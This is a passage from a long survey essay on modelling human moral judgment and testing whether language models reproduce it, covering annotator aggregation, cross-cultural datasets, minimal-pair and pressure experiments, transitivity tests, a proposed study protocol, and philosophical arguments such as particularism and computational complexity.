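Suppose 30% of texts involve care, and two annotators each miss it in half of those texts and wrongly report it in 10% of the others. If one says yes and the other no, the odds that the text involves care are (0.3/0.7) × (0.5/0.1) × (0.5/0.9) = 1.19, a probability of 54%. A majority vote would be tied, but the Bayesian model gives more weight to the yes because false alarms are rarer than misses.

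Skorski and Landowska report that Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick typically ranked among the top 25% of annotators. On average, the language models missed fewer moral foundations than people did (19.4% compared with 52.7%), but more often reported foundations that were not there (16.1% compared with 10.1%). All three models now have successors.

The ranking is less reliable than the size of the dataset suggests. The calculation counted each language model as an annotator alongside the humans, so the model's answers helped determine the correct labels. Its influence is large in the news collection, which has only about 1.3 human annotations per text. In the Reddit collection, six people did all the annotation, so a percentile rank means little.

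The method also assumes that every text has one correct label. That is reasonable when the question is whether a tweet expresses concern about harm. Applying the method unchanged to the question of whether euthanasia is wrong would be a mistake, because it would count a minority with different values as unreliable annotators.

### Whose judgments count?

All these measures depend on who supplied the judgments, so a high score is evidence of agreement with that group only. Dillion and colleagues expect language models to be most accurate about Western English speakers, whose writing makes up most of the training data, and they cite evidence that most models poorly represent Americans over 65 and very religious people. Schröder and colleagues' participants were all in the United States. Reddit users and visitors to the Moral Machine chose to take part, and Delphi's annotators were mostly educated,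 white Americans.

*Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025) presents UniMoral, a dataset of moral judgments in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Some of its dilemmas are based on psychological tests, and others come from Reddit. In each language, three people chose between two actions in every dilemma. Participants also completed the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire and a survey of cultural values, and described themselves in their own words. Arabic speakers scored higher on purity, for example, and Spanish speakers cared more about equality than English speakers did.

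Kumar and Jurgens tested whether three small language models could predict which action a particular person had chosen, given that person's questionnaire scores, self-description or earlier choices. Moral questionnaire scores helped most, but even with them the predictions were not significantly better than chance. Across all the tasks, the models did best in English, Spanish and Russian and were notably weaker in Arabic and Hindi. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and had at most 8 billion parameters, so larger current models might do better.

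The questionnaires may also be part of the problem, since they do not measure trade-offs between foundations. People may also be inconsistent. If they gave the same answer to a dilemma 80% of the time when asked again, and were equally inconsistent on every dilemma, the best possible accuracy would be about 89%. Researchers could estimate a noise ceiling for individuals by asking the same people twice. The John Templeton Foundation describes a project to learn a formal model of each person's moral decisions from hundreds of dilemmas, which would provide much more information about individuals than a questionnaire.

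UniMoral's dilemmas also vary less across languages than they could, because a language model wrote or rephrased them in English and the researchers then had them translated. Someone answering in Hindi judges a problem from an English-language test or forum, and problems that matter more in India may be missing. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) partly addresses this by combining UniMoral with a collection that Chinese authors wrote and annotated in Chinese. For the other four languages, native speakers still judge dilemmas translated from English.

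## Which tests separate a correct model from a good imitation?

A model can agree with people on every case in a test without reaching its answers the way they do. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations.

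Haas and colleagues call the main obstacle to testing for competence the facsimile problem. As *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) explains it, nothing in a language model's design guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer seems to express. The problem also affects hand-written formulas, which can fit people's verdicts for the wrong reasons if they have enough adjustable weights.

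Joshua May and his co-authors describe two further difficulties, which his university's news site illustrates (UAB Reporter, 2026). Moral multidimensionality means that many features of a situation can affect a judgment, while others should not. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually acceptable when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Moral pluralism means that standards vary between cultures and areas of life, so a system used worldwide has no single answer key. One symptom is that language models do worst where people are split, as Russo and colleagues found.

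Haas and colleagues call for both adversarial tests, which try to make an imitation fail, and confirmatory tests, which look for positive evidence of competence. Language models have probably read the standard moral dilemmas and the commentary on them, so adversarial tests need new cases. One example from Haas and colleagues involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes a half-brother. Texts that describe such a relationship are usually about incest, so a system that relies on wording may condemn the insemination, although it involves no sex between relatives.

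A descriptive model has to respond to the same features people do, including those that arguably should not matter, such as the order in which scenarios appear. Testing one therefore requires a comparison with people, which several of the studies below lack.

### Changing one feature at a time

The most direct test uses minimal pairs, cases that differ in only one feature. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) started with 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang's leader to save hostages. GPT-4o wrote up to three variants of each. One spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, one described the victims' suffering vividly, and one replaced strangers with people close to the agent, such as family.

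Sauter and Schirmer gave the dilemmas to 22 language models, asking each question 60 times in different wordings and orders. They then calculated

shift = *P*(break the rule in the variant) − *P*(break the rule in the original).

If a model chooses to kill the leader in 24 of 60 answers, and in 33 of 60 when the hostages are its family, the rate rises from 40% to 55%, a shift of 15 percentage points. Nearly all the models shifted towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 points. Models that followed the rules strictly in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

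The researchers also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. People shifted most when the victims were close to the agent (12.2 points), less when the text described suffering (10.5) and least when it spelled out the consequences (8.3). The models' average shifts were in the opposite order. The table shows how often four of the models agreed with people on the original dilemmas, and how strongly their shifts correlated with people's.

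| Model | Agreement on originals | Shifts: consequences | Shifts: suffering | Shifts: closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 (7B) | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

OpenHermes agreed least with people on the original dilemmas but matched their shifts best in two of the three columns. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that a model can agree with people on the original cases without agreeing on what changes the verdict. This is plausible, but the human data are limited. If the participants were spread evenly over four versions of each dilemma, about 33 people judged each version, and chance alone could easily move the human shift on a single dilemma by 12 points, which is as large as the average shift. Even a perfect model might therefore correlate poorly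 with the human shifts. The order of the three human averages is also uncertain, because the largest and smallest differ by only four points.

Minimal pairs can also detect biases. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) reports that Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found amplified cognitive biases in language models' moral decisions. These include omission bias, which is a preference for doing nothing, and an effect of yes-or-no wording that can reverse the decision.

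Testing for a bias towards "yes" or "no" requires a different pair of questions from testing for omission bias, the preference for inaction. To measure the effect of wording, researchers can ask "Should she report her friend?" in half the trials and "Should she keep quiet?" in the other half. If reporting and keeping quiet are the only options, the proportions of "yes" should add up to 100%. If each is 40%, the model is biased towards "no" under both wordings. To measure omission bias, researchers have to change which option requires action while keeping the outcomes the same. People also prefer inaction, so a descriptive model fails if it has no such preference or a much stronger one.

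### Pressure with and without reasons

An assurance that experts favour one answer gives no moral reason for it. Kim and Flanigan put such notes before 2,000 moral questions from ETHICS and 1,000 factual questions. Some notes cited leading experts and others cited a near-unanimous majority. Each endorsed either the answer the benchmark marks as right or one it marks as wrong. Nine language models gave 972,000 responses in total.

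Kim and Flanigan's measure of whether a model yields selectively is

*A* = *B* / *H*,

where *B* is the share of initially wrong answers that the model corrects when the note endorses the right one, and *H* is the share of initially right answers that it abandons when the note endorses the wrong one. A model that can tell good advice from bad should have an *A* well above 1. The table gives averages for the most strongly worded notes. (The last column averages the nine models' own ratios, so it differs from the ratio of the averages.)

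| Questions | Right before any note | Corrected (*B*) | Abandoned (*H*) | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 69.1% | 40.2% | 31.8% | 1.58 |
| Moral | 50.3% | 36.8% | 37.1% | 1.04 |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models cannot distinguish helpful from harmful pressure on moral questions. But the 50.3% in the first column is what guessing between two options would produce, which suggests another explanation. In both conditions the note contradicts the model's first answer, so if the first answers match the labels only by chance, *A* should be close to 1 whatever the model knows about morality.

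The researchers repeated the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models agreed, but their reported counts imply that the answers still matched the labels only 51% of the time. BERT's moral direction did far better than chance on pairs from ETHICS. Pairs are an easier format, but GPT-4o scoring at chance still suggests a problem with the labels or with how the researchers converted the questions.

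How readily the models change their answers does not depend on the labels. Strong notes overturned about 37% of moral answers on average, from about 10% for Llama 3.1 70B to more than 60% for GPT-4o-mini. Having the models reason briefly first raised the average to 51%, and telling them not to conform to outside opinion lowered it to about 17%. These results show that a verdict can depend on something other than the act, at least in these models, most of which are now quite old. The study had no human participants, so it does not show that the models differ from people, who also defer to experts and majorities.

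*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* proposes questioning the model's argument instead. Argumentation theory sorts arguments into types, each with its own critical questions. If a model argues that an act is wrong because it will cause harm, the examiner can ask how likely the harm is and whether anything could prevent it. An imitation should fail when the examiner challenges individual steps.

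This test is more informative than pressure alone, but a model trained on enough debates could defend a reason that had no influence on its verdict. People also sometimes fail this test, as research on moral dumbfounding found, so a model that could always defend its verdicts would differ from them in that respect.

### Do the choices add up to a ranking?

Many candidate models give each act a score for wrongness, for example by adding up weighted moral foundations. All such models predict that judgments are transitive, meaning that if *x* is at least as wrong as *y*, and *y* is at least as wrong as *z*, then *x* is at least as wrong as *z*. If someone judges a betrayal worse than a theft, the theft worse than an insult, and the insult worse than the betrayal, no set of scores can reproduce those judgments.

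Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five language models for transitivity in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They used vignettes by Clifford and colleagues, each of which violates one of seven principles, with care divided into physical and emotional care. For each of the 21 pairs of principles, the model had to choose the worse violation. Each model judged six sets of vignettes, from the most to the least severe, in two orders of presentation, for a total of 60 sets of choices. The researchers read the probability of each choice directly from the model instead of estimating it from repeated answers.

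| Requirement | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking predicts every choice with a probability of at least 0.5 | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking predicts every choice with a probability of at least 0.9 | 8 of 60 |
| The probabilities could come from switching between several rankings | 13 of 60 |

Far more sets met the first requirement (36 of 60) than chance would produce, though Wasson and colleagues emphasise the failures. Seven principles can be ranked in 5,040 ways and 21 choices can form 2,097,152 patterns, so random choices would meet the first requirement only 0.24% of the time. The models' choices clearly have some structure. GPT-5.2's choices had the most, with 10 of its 12 sets meeting the first requirement and six meeting the second.

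Presentation order is a bigger problem. Swapping the two vignettes in each pair changed the ranking or the violations of transitivity in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical care fell from the most serious concern to the second least serious. People are also sensitive to order, but the study does not compare the size of the effect between people and models.

Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, which hid most of this instability. Four of the five models then appeared to have a stable ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last, much like most people's.

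| Probability of judging | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* worse than *y* | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| *y* worse than *z* | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| *x* worse than *z* | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

In Set 1, *x* is worse than *y*, *y* is worse than *z*, and *z* is worse than *x*, so the comparisons form a cycle. Set 2 has a cycle in the opposite direction. Their average gives the ranking *x*, *y*, *z*, which neither set contains.

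However, if a model simply favours whichever option comes first, averaging the two orders removes that bias and may reveal a real ranking. A fairer test would average the two orders within each set but keep the sets separate. The models also had to answer without deliberating, which could have made them less consistent.

Transitivity is only a minimum requirement in any case. A system that ranked violations by the length of the sentence would pass perfectly.

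### The same verdict with different motives

People who judge an act also form a view of why the agent did it. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher used a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. The doctor either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. In two published samples, 125 and 742 people had rated the doctor's motives and moral character from 1 to 6. Five language models rated the same motives and character on the same scale.

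In the smaller sample's version of the story, the models' average character ratings for the four endings correlated with people's ratings at 0.90 to 0.95. The table shows how the ratings changed when the doctor reported the fraud instead of staying silent.

| Rating | People | Range across five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acting from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
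| Wanting to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Hostility to the colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought better of a doctor who reported the fraud, but they also suspected more hostility and saw no greater wish to help. Every model rated the doctor's wish to help higher, and none raised its hostility rating as much as people did. In four of the five models, hostility ratings were also less closely linked to poor character ratings than they were in people.

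These differences could produce wrong verdicts in new cases. If the colleague had just won a promotion that the doctor wanted, people who already suspect hostility might think much worse of the doctor, while a model that attributes mainly kindness to the doctor might hardly change its rating. The study did not include that version, so this prediction still needs testing. Wu and Dreher used only one story and did not preregister their analyses. Because participants and models gave all their ratings together, the results also cannot show whether either judged the motive before the character.

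### Written reasons and unlabelled facts

Another approach is to grade the reasoning that a language model writes. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral scenarios and 23,018 criteria, which 53 experts, mostly with doctorates, wrote for them. A criterion might be that the response considers a particular patient's interests. Each has a weight *p* from −3 (a critical fault) to +3 (a critical merit). A response's score is

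*s* = Σ *r*ⱼ|*p*ⱼ| / Σ |*p*ⱼ|,

where *r*ⱼ is 1 if the response has the merit or avoids the fault, and −1 otherwise. With weights of 3, 2 and −3, a response that has the first merit, lacks the second and avoids the fault scores (3 − 2 + 3)/8 = 0.5.

Another language model does the grading, with an F1 score of at least 76 against human graders. The grading does not appear to favour one side of a dilemma. When experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, the two sides received average scores of 0.53 and 0.55.

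On average, the 14 models tested satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. (These figures come from the paper's table; its text gives lower ones.) Scores barely correlated with results on tests of mathematics, coding and general reasoning. In several model families, smaller models scored higher, possibly because they wrote longer reasoning.

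*MoReBench* is a good test of whether a model can write a thorough moral analysis, but a weak test for exposing an imitation, because imitations are best at producing text that looks like good reasoning. For some commercial models, the researchers could grade only a summary of the reasoning. Experts also wrote the criteria to describe good reasoning rather than how people usually reason, so a model that reasoned like an ordinary person might score badly.

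Most test cases also make the moral problem easy to find, because the writer has already left out nearly everything irrelevant. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and argues that evaluations rely too heavily on matching verdicts to a supposed ground truth. It calls for tests that supply unfiltered information. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) assesses five aspects of moral competence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes that paper's method as scoring how well a model identifies, weighs and combines morally relevant features, compared with ethicists.

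A test of this kind could use a month of messages between hospital staff, mostly about rotas and lunch, with one message mentioning that somebody has switched off an alarm. The model would have to summarise the messages without any hint that they contain a moral problem. Researchers would need to count false alarms as well as missed problems, because a model could catch every problem by objecting to everything. They would also need to have people read the same messages for comparison, since busy people overlook moral problems too.

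Liu and colleagues' experiments hardly tested this ability, because their short items gave the model little to search through.

### A protocol for the four-component model

The protocol below is unpublished and combines these methods with some additions. It tests whether action, consequence, moral foundations and sentiment explain people's judgments, and whether all four are necessary.

1. Write several dozen new stories in which someone comments on an act. Vary independently what the agent does, what happens as a result, which foundation the act touches and what the speaker thinks of it. With two settings for each, a story has 2⁴ = 16 versions.
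2. Add changes that the four components leave out, such as what the agent believed, and changes that should not matter, such as the order of the answers.
3. Ask people who do not know the hypotheses to check that each change affects only the intended component. This will be hardest for foundations, because a new foundation often brings a new kind of harm with it.
4. Record what each rival model predicts before anyone judges the stories, including where it predicts nothing. Fix the version of every language model.
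5. Ask people how wrong the act is and, separately, how acceptable the speaker's remark is. Show each person only one version of any story.
6. Have one language model extract the four components, and let a second model see only those components when it gives the verdict. With access to the story, the second model could use information that the components leave out.
7. Remove one component at a time and retrain the second model, with irrelevant text of the same length in its place. Liu and colleagues report no experiment of this kind. A component is unnecessary if accuracy stays the same without it.
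8. Compare the models on kinds of story that were not used to fit any of them. A model fitted to stories about injury, for example, should also have to predict judgments about broken promises.

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, and a difference of half a point matters. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.5/0.5)² = 141 people for each version of a story. The same people can judge one version of each of many stories, so adding stories need not require more people.

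The score should depend on how verdicts change, because a model can predict the original verdicts well and still miss the changes. If *h* is the change in people's average rating between two versions and *m* is the change that the model predicts, a simple score is

1 − Σ(*m* − *h*)² / Σ*h*².

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that never changes its answer scores 0. If people's ratings change by +1.0, 0 and −0.8, and a model predicts +0.5, +0.3 and −0.6, its score is 1 − 0.38/1.64 = 0.77. Random variation in the human ratings limits this score, as it limits a correlation.

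### Which result would count against which model?

In an invented story, Lena sees a grass fire heading for her house and opens a sluice gate. The water puts out the fire, then runs into her neighbour's vegetable garden and ruins it. A passer-by says Lena's act was shameful. The table shows how each change to the story should affect judgments of Lena's act, according to three of the candidate models.

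| Change to the story | Four components | Act tree | Virtual bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fire will stop only if the garden floods | no change | worse | no change |
| The neighbour is known to refuse any payment for damage | no change | no change | worse |
| Lena does not know that the water will reach the garden | no change | better | no prediction |
| The village council has banned opening the gate | worse | no prediction | no prediction |
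| The gate falls open by itself and Lena leaves it open | no prediction | better | no change |
| The passer-by praises Lena instead | no change | no change | no change |

In the first row, Lena's movement, the damage and the benefit stay the same, but the flooding becomes a means of stopping the fire instead of a side effect. If people judge her more harshly, that counts against the four-component model and virtual bargaining. In the second row, a harsher judgment counts against the four-component model and the act tree. If neither change affects people's judgments, the four-component model passes both tests, the act tree fails the first, and virtual bargaining fails the second.

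The third row is probably the hardest test for the four-component model. Cushman's welding study suggests that people will excuse Lena's ignorance, but the model can't predict this because the action, the damage, the foundations and the passer-by's attitude are all the same.

The ban in the fourth row adds a violation of authority without changing the damage. If people don't think the ban makes the act worse, the foundations step has failed in this case. In the fifth row, the four-component model registers a different action but has no rule for how much less wrong it is to let something happen than to do it. Its supporters would have to supply one before the experiment.

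The last row tests whether sentiment affects the verdict. In all three models, the passer-by's opinion should not change the verdict on Lena, but the four-component model also predicts opposite verdicts on the two remarks. A system that relies on tone could fail by judging Lena's act more leniently when it reads the praise.

These entries are one reading of each theory, and each theory's supporters might dispute some of them. The supporters should fill in their own column before the experiment, so that nobody can reinterpret a failed prediction afterwards. A single story could mislead, because people may have particular views about fires or vegetable gardens. The same pattern would have to appear in most of the stories.

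A language model that reads the whole story and skips the four steps might predict every row correctly. Researchers could use the rows that only it got right to see what the four-component model might be missing. If one of them was the row about Lena's ignorance, the obvious addition would be a step for the agent's beliefs. The revised model would need to be tested on new stories, because it was revised to fit the old ones.

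## Are there reasons of principle why no model could be complete?

Researchers could keep adding steps to the four-component model whenever a new story exposed a gap. Some philosophers think these revisions would never end. If they are right, more data and better experiments will not produce a complete model. To establish this, an argument has to rule out every model, however complicated, not only the short formulas researchers have tried so far. It also has to apply to the judgments people actually make, because a descriptive model could succeed even if people never agreed on what is right.

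### Can principles capture moral judgment?

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, rejects the idea that a good person's judgments about what to do can be deduced from general principles (people should keep their promises) and facts (she promised to come). He thinks that however carefully she wrote out her principles, there would be cases where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Finding the result wrong need not mean she had changed her mind, because no formula could have captured her view in the first place.

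McDowell uses kindness as an example. A kind person usually avoids upsetting others, but sometimes one person's rights matter more than another's feelings, so she also has to recognise rights. McDowell extends this to all the virtues and concludes that they are a single ability to see what a situation requires. He also argues that some considerations silence others instead of outweighing them. When courage requires a brave person to stay, she doesn't see the danger as a reason to leave, not even a weaker one.

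Silencing is a problem for any model that adds up weighted features, because danger would keep its weight in every sum. A formula in which features interact can represent silencing. Let *r* be the size of the risk, and let *d* be 1 if courage requires staying and 0 if not. The strength of the reason to leave is then *r* × (1 − *d*), which is 0 when courage requires staying and *r* otherwise.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends a more radical view, particularism. PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism* quotes his claim that moral thought in no way depends on a suitable supply of principles. His main argument is holism about reasons, the view that a feature can count for an act in one case and against it, or not at all, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. Its humor is normally a reason to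 make it, but may be no reason if the remark is also offensive, and in some settings is a reason to keep quiet.

Holism alone does not rule out principles, because the way context changes a reason may itself follow a rule. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, by Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, describes someone who breaks a promise, which seems wrong. It seems right once we learn that this was necessary to save a life, and wrong again once we learn that it also caused many more deaths. All three judgments follow from one short rule, that breaking a promise is wrong unless it prevents more deaths than it causes. Kant arguably accepted a similar pattern, in which someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only if the moral law permits it.

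A particularist can reply that the list of exceptions has no end. Richard Holton holds that each moral truth is explained by some principle, but that no finite set of principles explains them all. He reads "lying is wrong" as "if an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other principle overrides this one. The clause makes the principle more plausible, but most of the modeller's work remains, because a program cannot check the clause without some way of telling what else might matter.

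McDowell also uses an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil who is told to keep adding 2 answers correctly up to 1,000 and then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. The earlier answers fit both "add 2" and a rule that changes at 1,000, so no finite series of answers can prove which rule someone is following. However, this is equally true of arithmetic, and nobody concludes from this that a calculator is a bad model of addition.

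### Does this rule out a learned function?

Philosophers on both sides usually accept that two situations cannot differ morally unless they differ in some non-moral way. If they are right, there is a function from full descriptions of situations to correct verdicts, though it may be only an enormous list. Both sides generally agree that such a list would not count as a set of principles, because it would be full of irrelevant details and explain nothing. The judgments that a descriptive model has to match come from finite brains, so they presumably have a finite description, though perhaps not one that anyone could read.

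McDowell's and Dancy's arguments therefore count against short lists of principles more than against learned functions. Dancy himself suggested that neural networks might show how people could learn right from wrong without moral rules. Guarini tested this suggestion with a small network that classified acts as permissible or impermissible. In every case, Jack or Jill killed the other or let the other die, with one of a few motives and consequences. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on another 267.

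Guarini then examined the network's internal representations. The network had received no information about which cases were similar, but its representations separated permissible from impermissible acts along a single main direction. He argues that contributory standards describe its behaviour better than Dancy's holism does. A contributory standard specifies whether a feature counts for or against an act without settling the verdict. For example, killing always counts against an act, but self-defence may count more strongly in its favour. The result shows that rules of this kind can describe a network's behaviour even when it learned without explicit moral rules. But the cases involved only two people and two kinds of act, which left little room for the endless exceptions that particularists have in mind.

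Guarini's earlier paper, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, uses "surveyable" for standards of limited length and complexity. Moral judgment could be learnable without being surveyable. Researchers might then have a network that predicts people's judgments very well but no short statement of how it does so, which was also the objection to counting Delphi as a theory.

Some particularists make a stronger claim that would threaten learned functions as well. They say that morality is "shapeless", meaning that the acts we correctly call cruel, for instance, have nothing in common that we could describe in non-moral terms. On a weak reading, the meaning of "cruel" does not tell us what cruel acts have in common, but we could still discover it. On a strong reading, they have no such common feature, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith object that people could not then learn to use the word.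 *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) offers a limited defence of shapelessness against them.

Researchers could test the strong reading. If cruel acts have no common pattern, a system trained on descriptions of some kinds of cruelty should do no better than chance on entirely different kinds. But people recognise new forms of cruelty, and something in the descriptions must prompt them to do so. Strong shapelessness is therefore an unlikely account of ordinary judgment, even if the pattern turns out to be very complicated.

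According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, one of the main motives for particularism is that brilliant philosophers have searched for true moral principles for centuries without finding any that won wide agreement. But they were mostly looking for short principles about what is right. Their failure is some evidence that no such principles exist, and much weaker evidence against long descriptions of how people judge, learned from data, which nobody could have built until recently.

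### Is there one thing to model?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and the psychologist Thalia Wheatley doubt that moral judgment is a single subject. They considered six features that all moral judgments might share: their content, feel, force, form, function and underlying brain mechanisms. They concluded that none of the six unifies moral judgments, and that researchers should study smaller, carefully defined groups of them.

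Moral judgment might need several models and a procedure for choosing between them, much as jade needs two chemical formulas. The word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different compositions. No single formula describes both, but mineralogists have a formula for each and can tell the minerals apart.

Using a single model could then be misleading. Young and Saxe found that innocent intentions excuse harm more than they excuse impurity. Suppose, for illustration, that an innocent intention lowers blame by 4 points for harm and 1 point for impurity. A model that ignored the kind of violation and was fitted to equal numbers of harm and impurity cases would estimate a reduction of 2.5 points, which is wrong for both. Two separate models would fit, and so would a single model that let the effect of intention depend on the kind of violation.

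The jade comparison has a weakness, because one act can belong to several moral kinds at once. A hospital that secretly sells parts of a dead patient's body deceives the family, hurts them if they find out and, many people would say, desecrates the body. Separate models would give three answers, and something would still have to combine them into a verdict. If people regularly reach one overall judgment about such acts, at least the last step of moral judgment may be the same for every kind.

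Finding no common feature among six candidates also doesn't show that none exists. Dyadic morality and resource-rational contractualism each propose one, although both have trouble with some kinds of judgment. Even if Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley are right, their argument rules out a uniform model but not a complete one. It may help explain why progress has been slow, because researchers who generalise from trolley problems may be describing something different from those who generalise from disgusting but harmless acts.

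### How much calculation does morality require?

A procedure can be precise and still take too long to carry out. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) applies complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. The important quantity is how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, because a faster computer helps little if the growth is steep enough. The table explains the main terms. "Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

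| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | solvable in polynomial time | picking the best single act when every outcome is known |
| NP | a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time | deciding whether any plan reaches a given value, if each plan is quick to check |
| NP-hard | at least as hard as every problem in NP | calculating exact probabilities in an arbitrary network of causes |
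| PSPACE-complete | among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory | planning a fixed number of steps ahead without seeing the whole situation |
| Undecidable | no algorithm can solve every case | finding the best such plan with no limit on how far ahead to look |

Nearly all computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are, no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

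Consequentialism runs into trouble as soon as acts can be combined, because the value of a combination may differ from the sum of its parts. With four possible acts, an agent has to compare 15 combinations, or 64 if the order matters. With 20 acts there are about a million combinations and 6.6 × 10¹⁸ ordered sequences. A computer that evaluated a billion sequences a second would need about 210 years to check them all. Even if order doesn't matter, 60 acts would take about 37 years at that speed. (For a problem of the same size, Stenseke gives 37 billion years, which is a slip.)

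All this assumes the agent already knows what each plan would lead to. Predicting outcomes is also hard, and for arbitrary causal networks even approximating probabilities is NP-hard.

Duty-based ethics also faces this problem. Stenseke finds difficulties in applying general rules, anticipating what other agents will do, reasoning logically about obligations and interpreting the wording of rules. For example, if someone has made many promises and some pairs conflict, working out how to break as few as possible is a well-known NP-hard problem. Stenseke treats virtue ethics as learning from experience. One difficulty with this is the number of examples a learner needs, since the available examples can be arbitrarily misleading. Another is that trial and error is dangerous when a mistake could be catastrophic.

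Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This seems right if "perfect" means finding the exact best answer to every problem that could arise under a normative theory. But the results describe the worst cases, and Stenseke notes several ways to avoid them. Small problems are easy, and some large ones have a structure that makes them easier to solve. In a chain where each event depends only on the one before, the work of calculating a probability grows in proportion to the length of the chain. An agent can also accept an answer that is good enough, although someone then has to decide what counts as good enough. If the best option is worth 100 and the best approximation 50, the theory may not determine whether 50 is acceptable.

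For a model of human judgment, the results mainly help rule out theories of the process. People judge a short story within seconds, so a theory that requires an impossibly long calculation is wrong about how they do it, even if its answers are right. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention, for example, looks for the smallest set of outcomes that would remove the agent's motive. Checking every set is easy with five outcomes, which form 31 sets, but not with 60. The definition could still describe the judgments people make, but people would need a quicker way of reaching them. The theory has to specify that shortcut and the cases in which it works. Calling it an approximation isn't enough, because some approximations are also NP-hard.

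### Breadth, depth and regret

*Bounded Morality* represents this problem as a choice about where to save effort. Kanwal and colleagues measure breadth by counting the people or groups that an agent represents and the links between them. In a simple version of their model, the cost of a calculation is

cost = *αb* + *βbHᵖ*,

where *b* is breadth, *H* is depth (the number of steps ahead), *α* and *β* are positive constants, and *p* is at least 1. With a fixed budget, more breadth means less depth. Moral regret is the value that the agent loses as a result:

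regret = value of the best action − value of the action chosen,

with both values calculated as if the agent could consider everyone affected and look ahead without limit.

Their worked example is a social network with two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects the two sides. A moderator can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarisation at once but cause resentment, which spreads slowly through the network. The table shows the value of each option, and values closer to zero are better.

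| Steps considered | Extremists only | Connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks only two steps ahead will sanction the connector and miss the backlash, which gives a regret of about 0.32. Looking ten steps ahead leads to the better choice. But a moderator who puts the extremists and the connector into one group has to treat them alike, and so cannot sanction the extremists alone. Looking further ahead then does not change the regret.

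To illustrate the trade-off, suppose *α*, *β* and *p* are all 1 and the budget is 33. The full network has five people and six links, so its breadth is 11 and the budget allows a depth of 2. The moderator makes the wrong choice because they do not see the backlash. A network of two groups with one link has a breadth of 3 and allows a depth of 10, but the moderator still chooses wrongly because the better option is missing. Keeping the extremists, the connector and the moderates as three groups gives a breadth of 5 and allows a depth of 5. This network includes the better option, although Kanwal and colleagues do not report whether five steps are enough to reveal its advantage.

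Kanwal and colleagues conclude that people with the same values can disagree because they use different shortcuts to cope with limited time and information. This is plausible for the two moderators, who both want less polarisation. It is less plausible for disagreements between ethical theories, because the framework measures regret against an ideal that is already a sum of welfare over people, relationships and time. Suppose one policy gives two people 10 and 0 units of welfare, and another gives them 4 each. The first has the larger total, so choosing the second counts as a regret of 2. Kanwal and colleagues represent contractualism as choosing the policy that is best for whoever does worst, which is the second. A contractualist of this kind would still choose it with unlimited time and information, so her choice isn't a shortcut to the largest total.

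Kanwal and colleagues could reply that they leave the content of welfare open, so it could include fairness or respect for rights. But if the welfare function includes a prohibition on using people, following that prohibition is part of the ideal and not a way to save effort. The framework can measure how far limited agents fall short of a standard once someone has chosen it, but it cannot show that the rival theories all approximate the same standard.

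### What should a complete model match?

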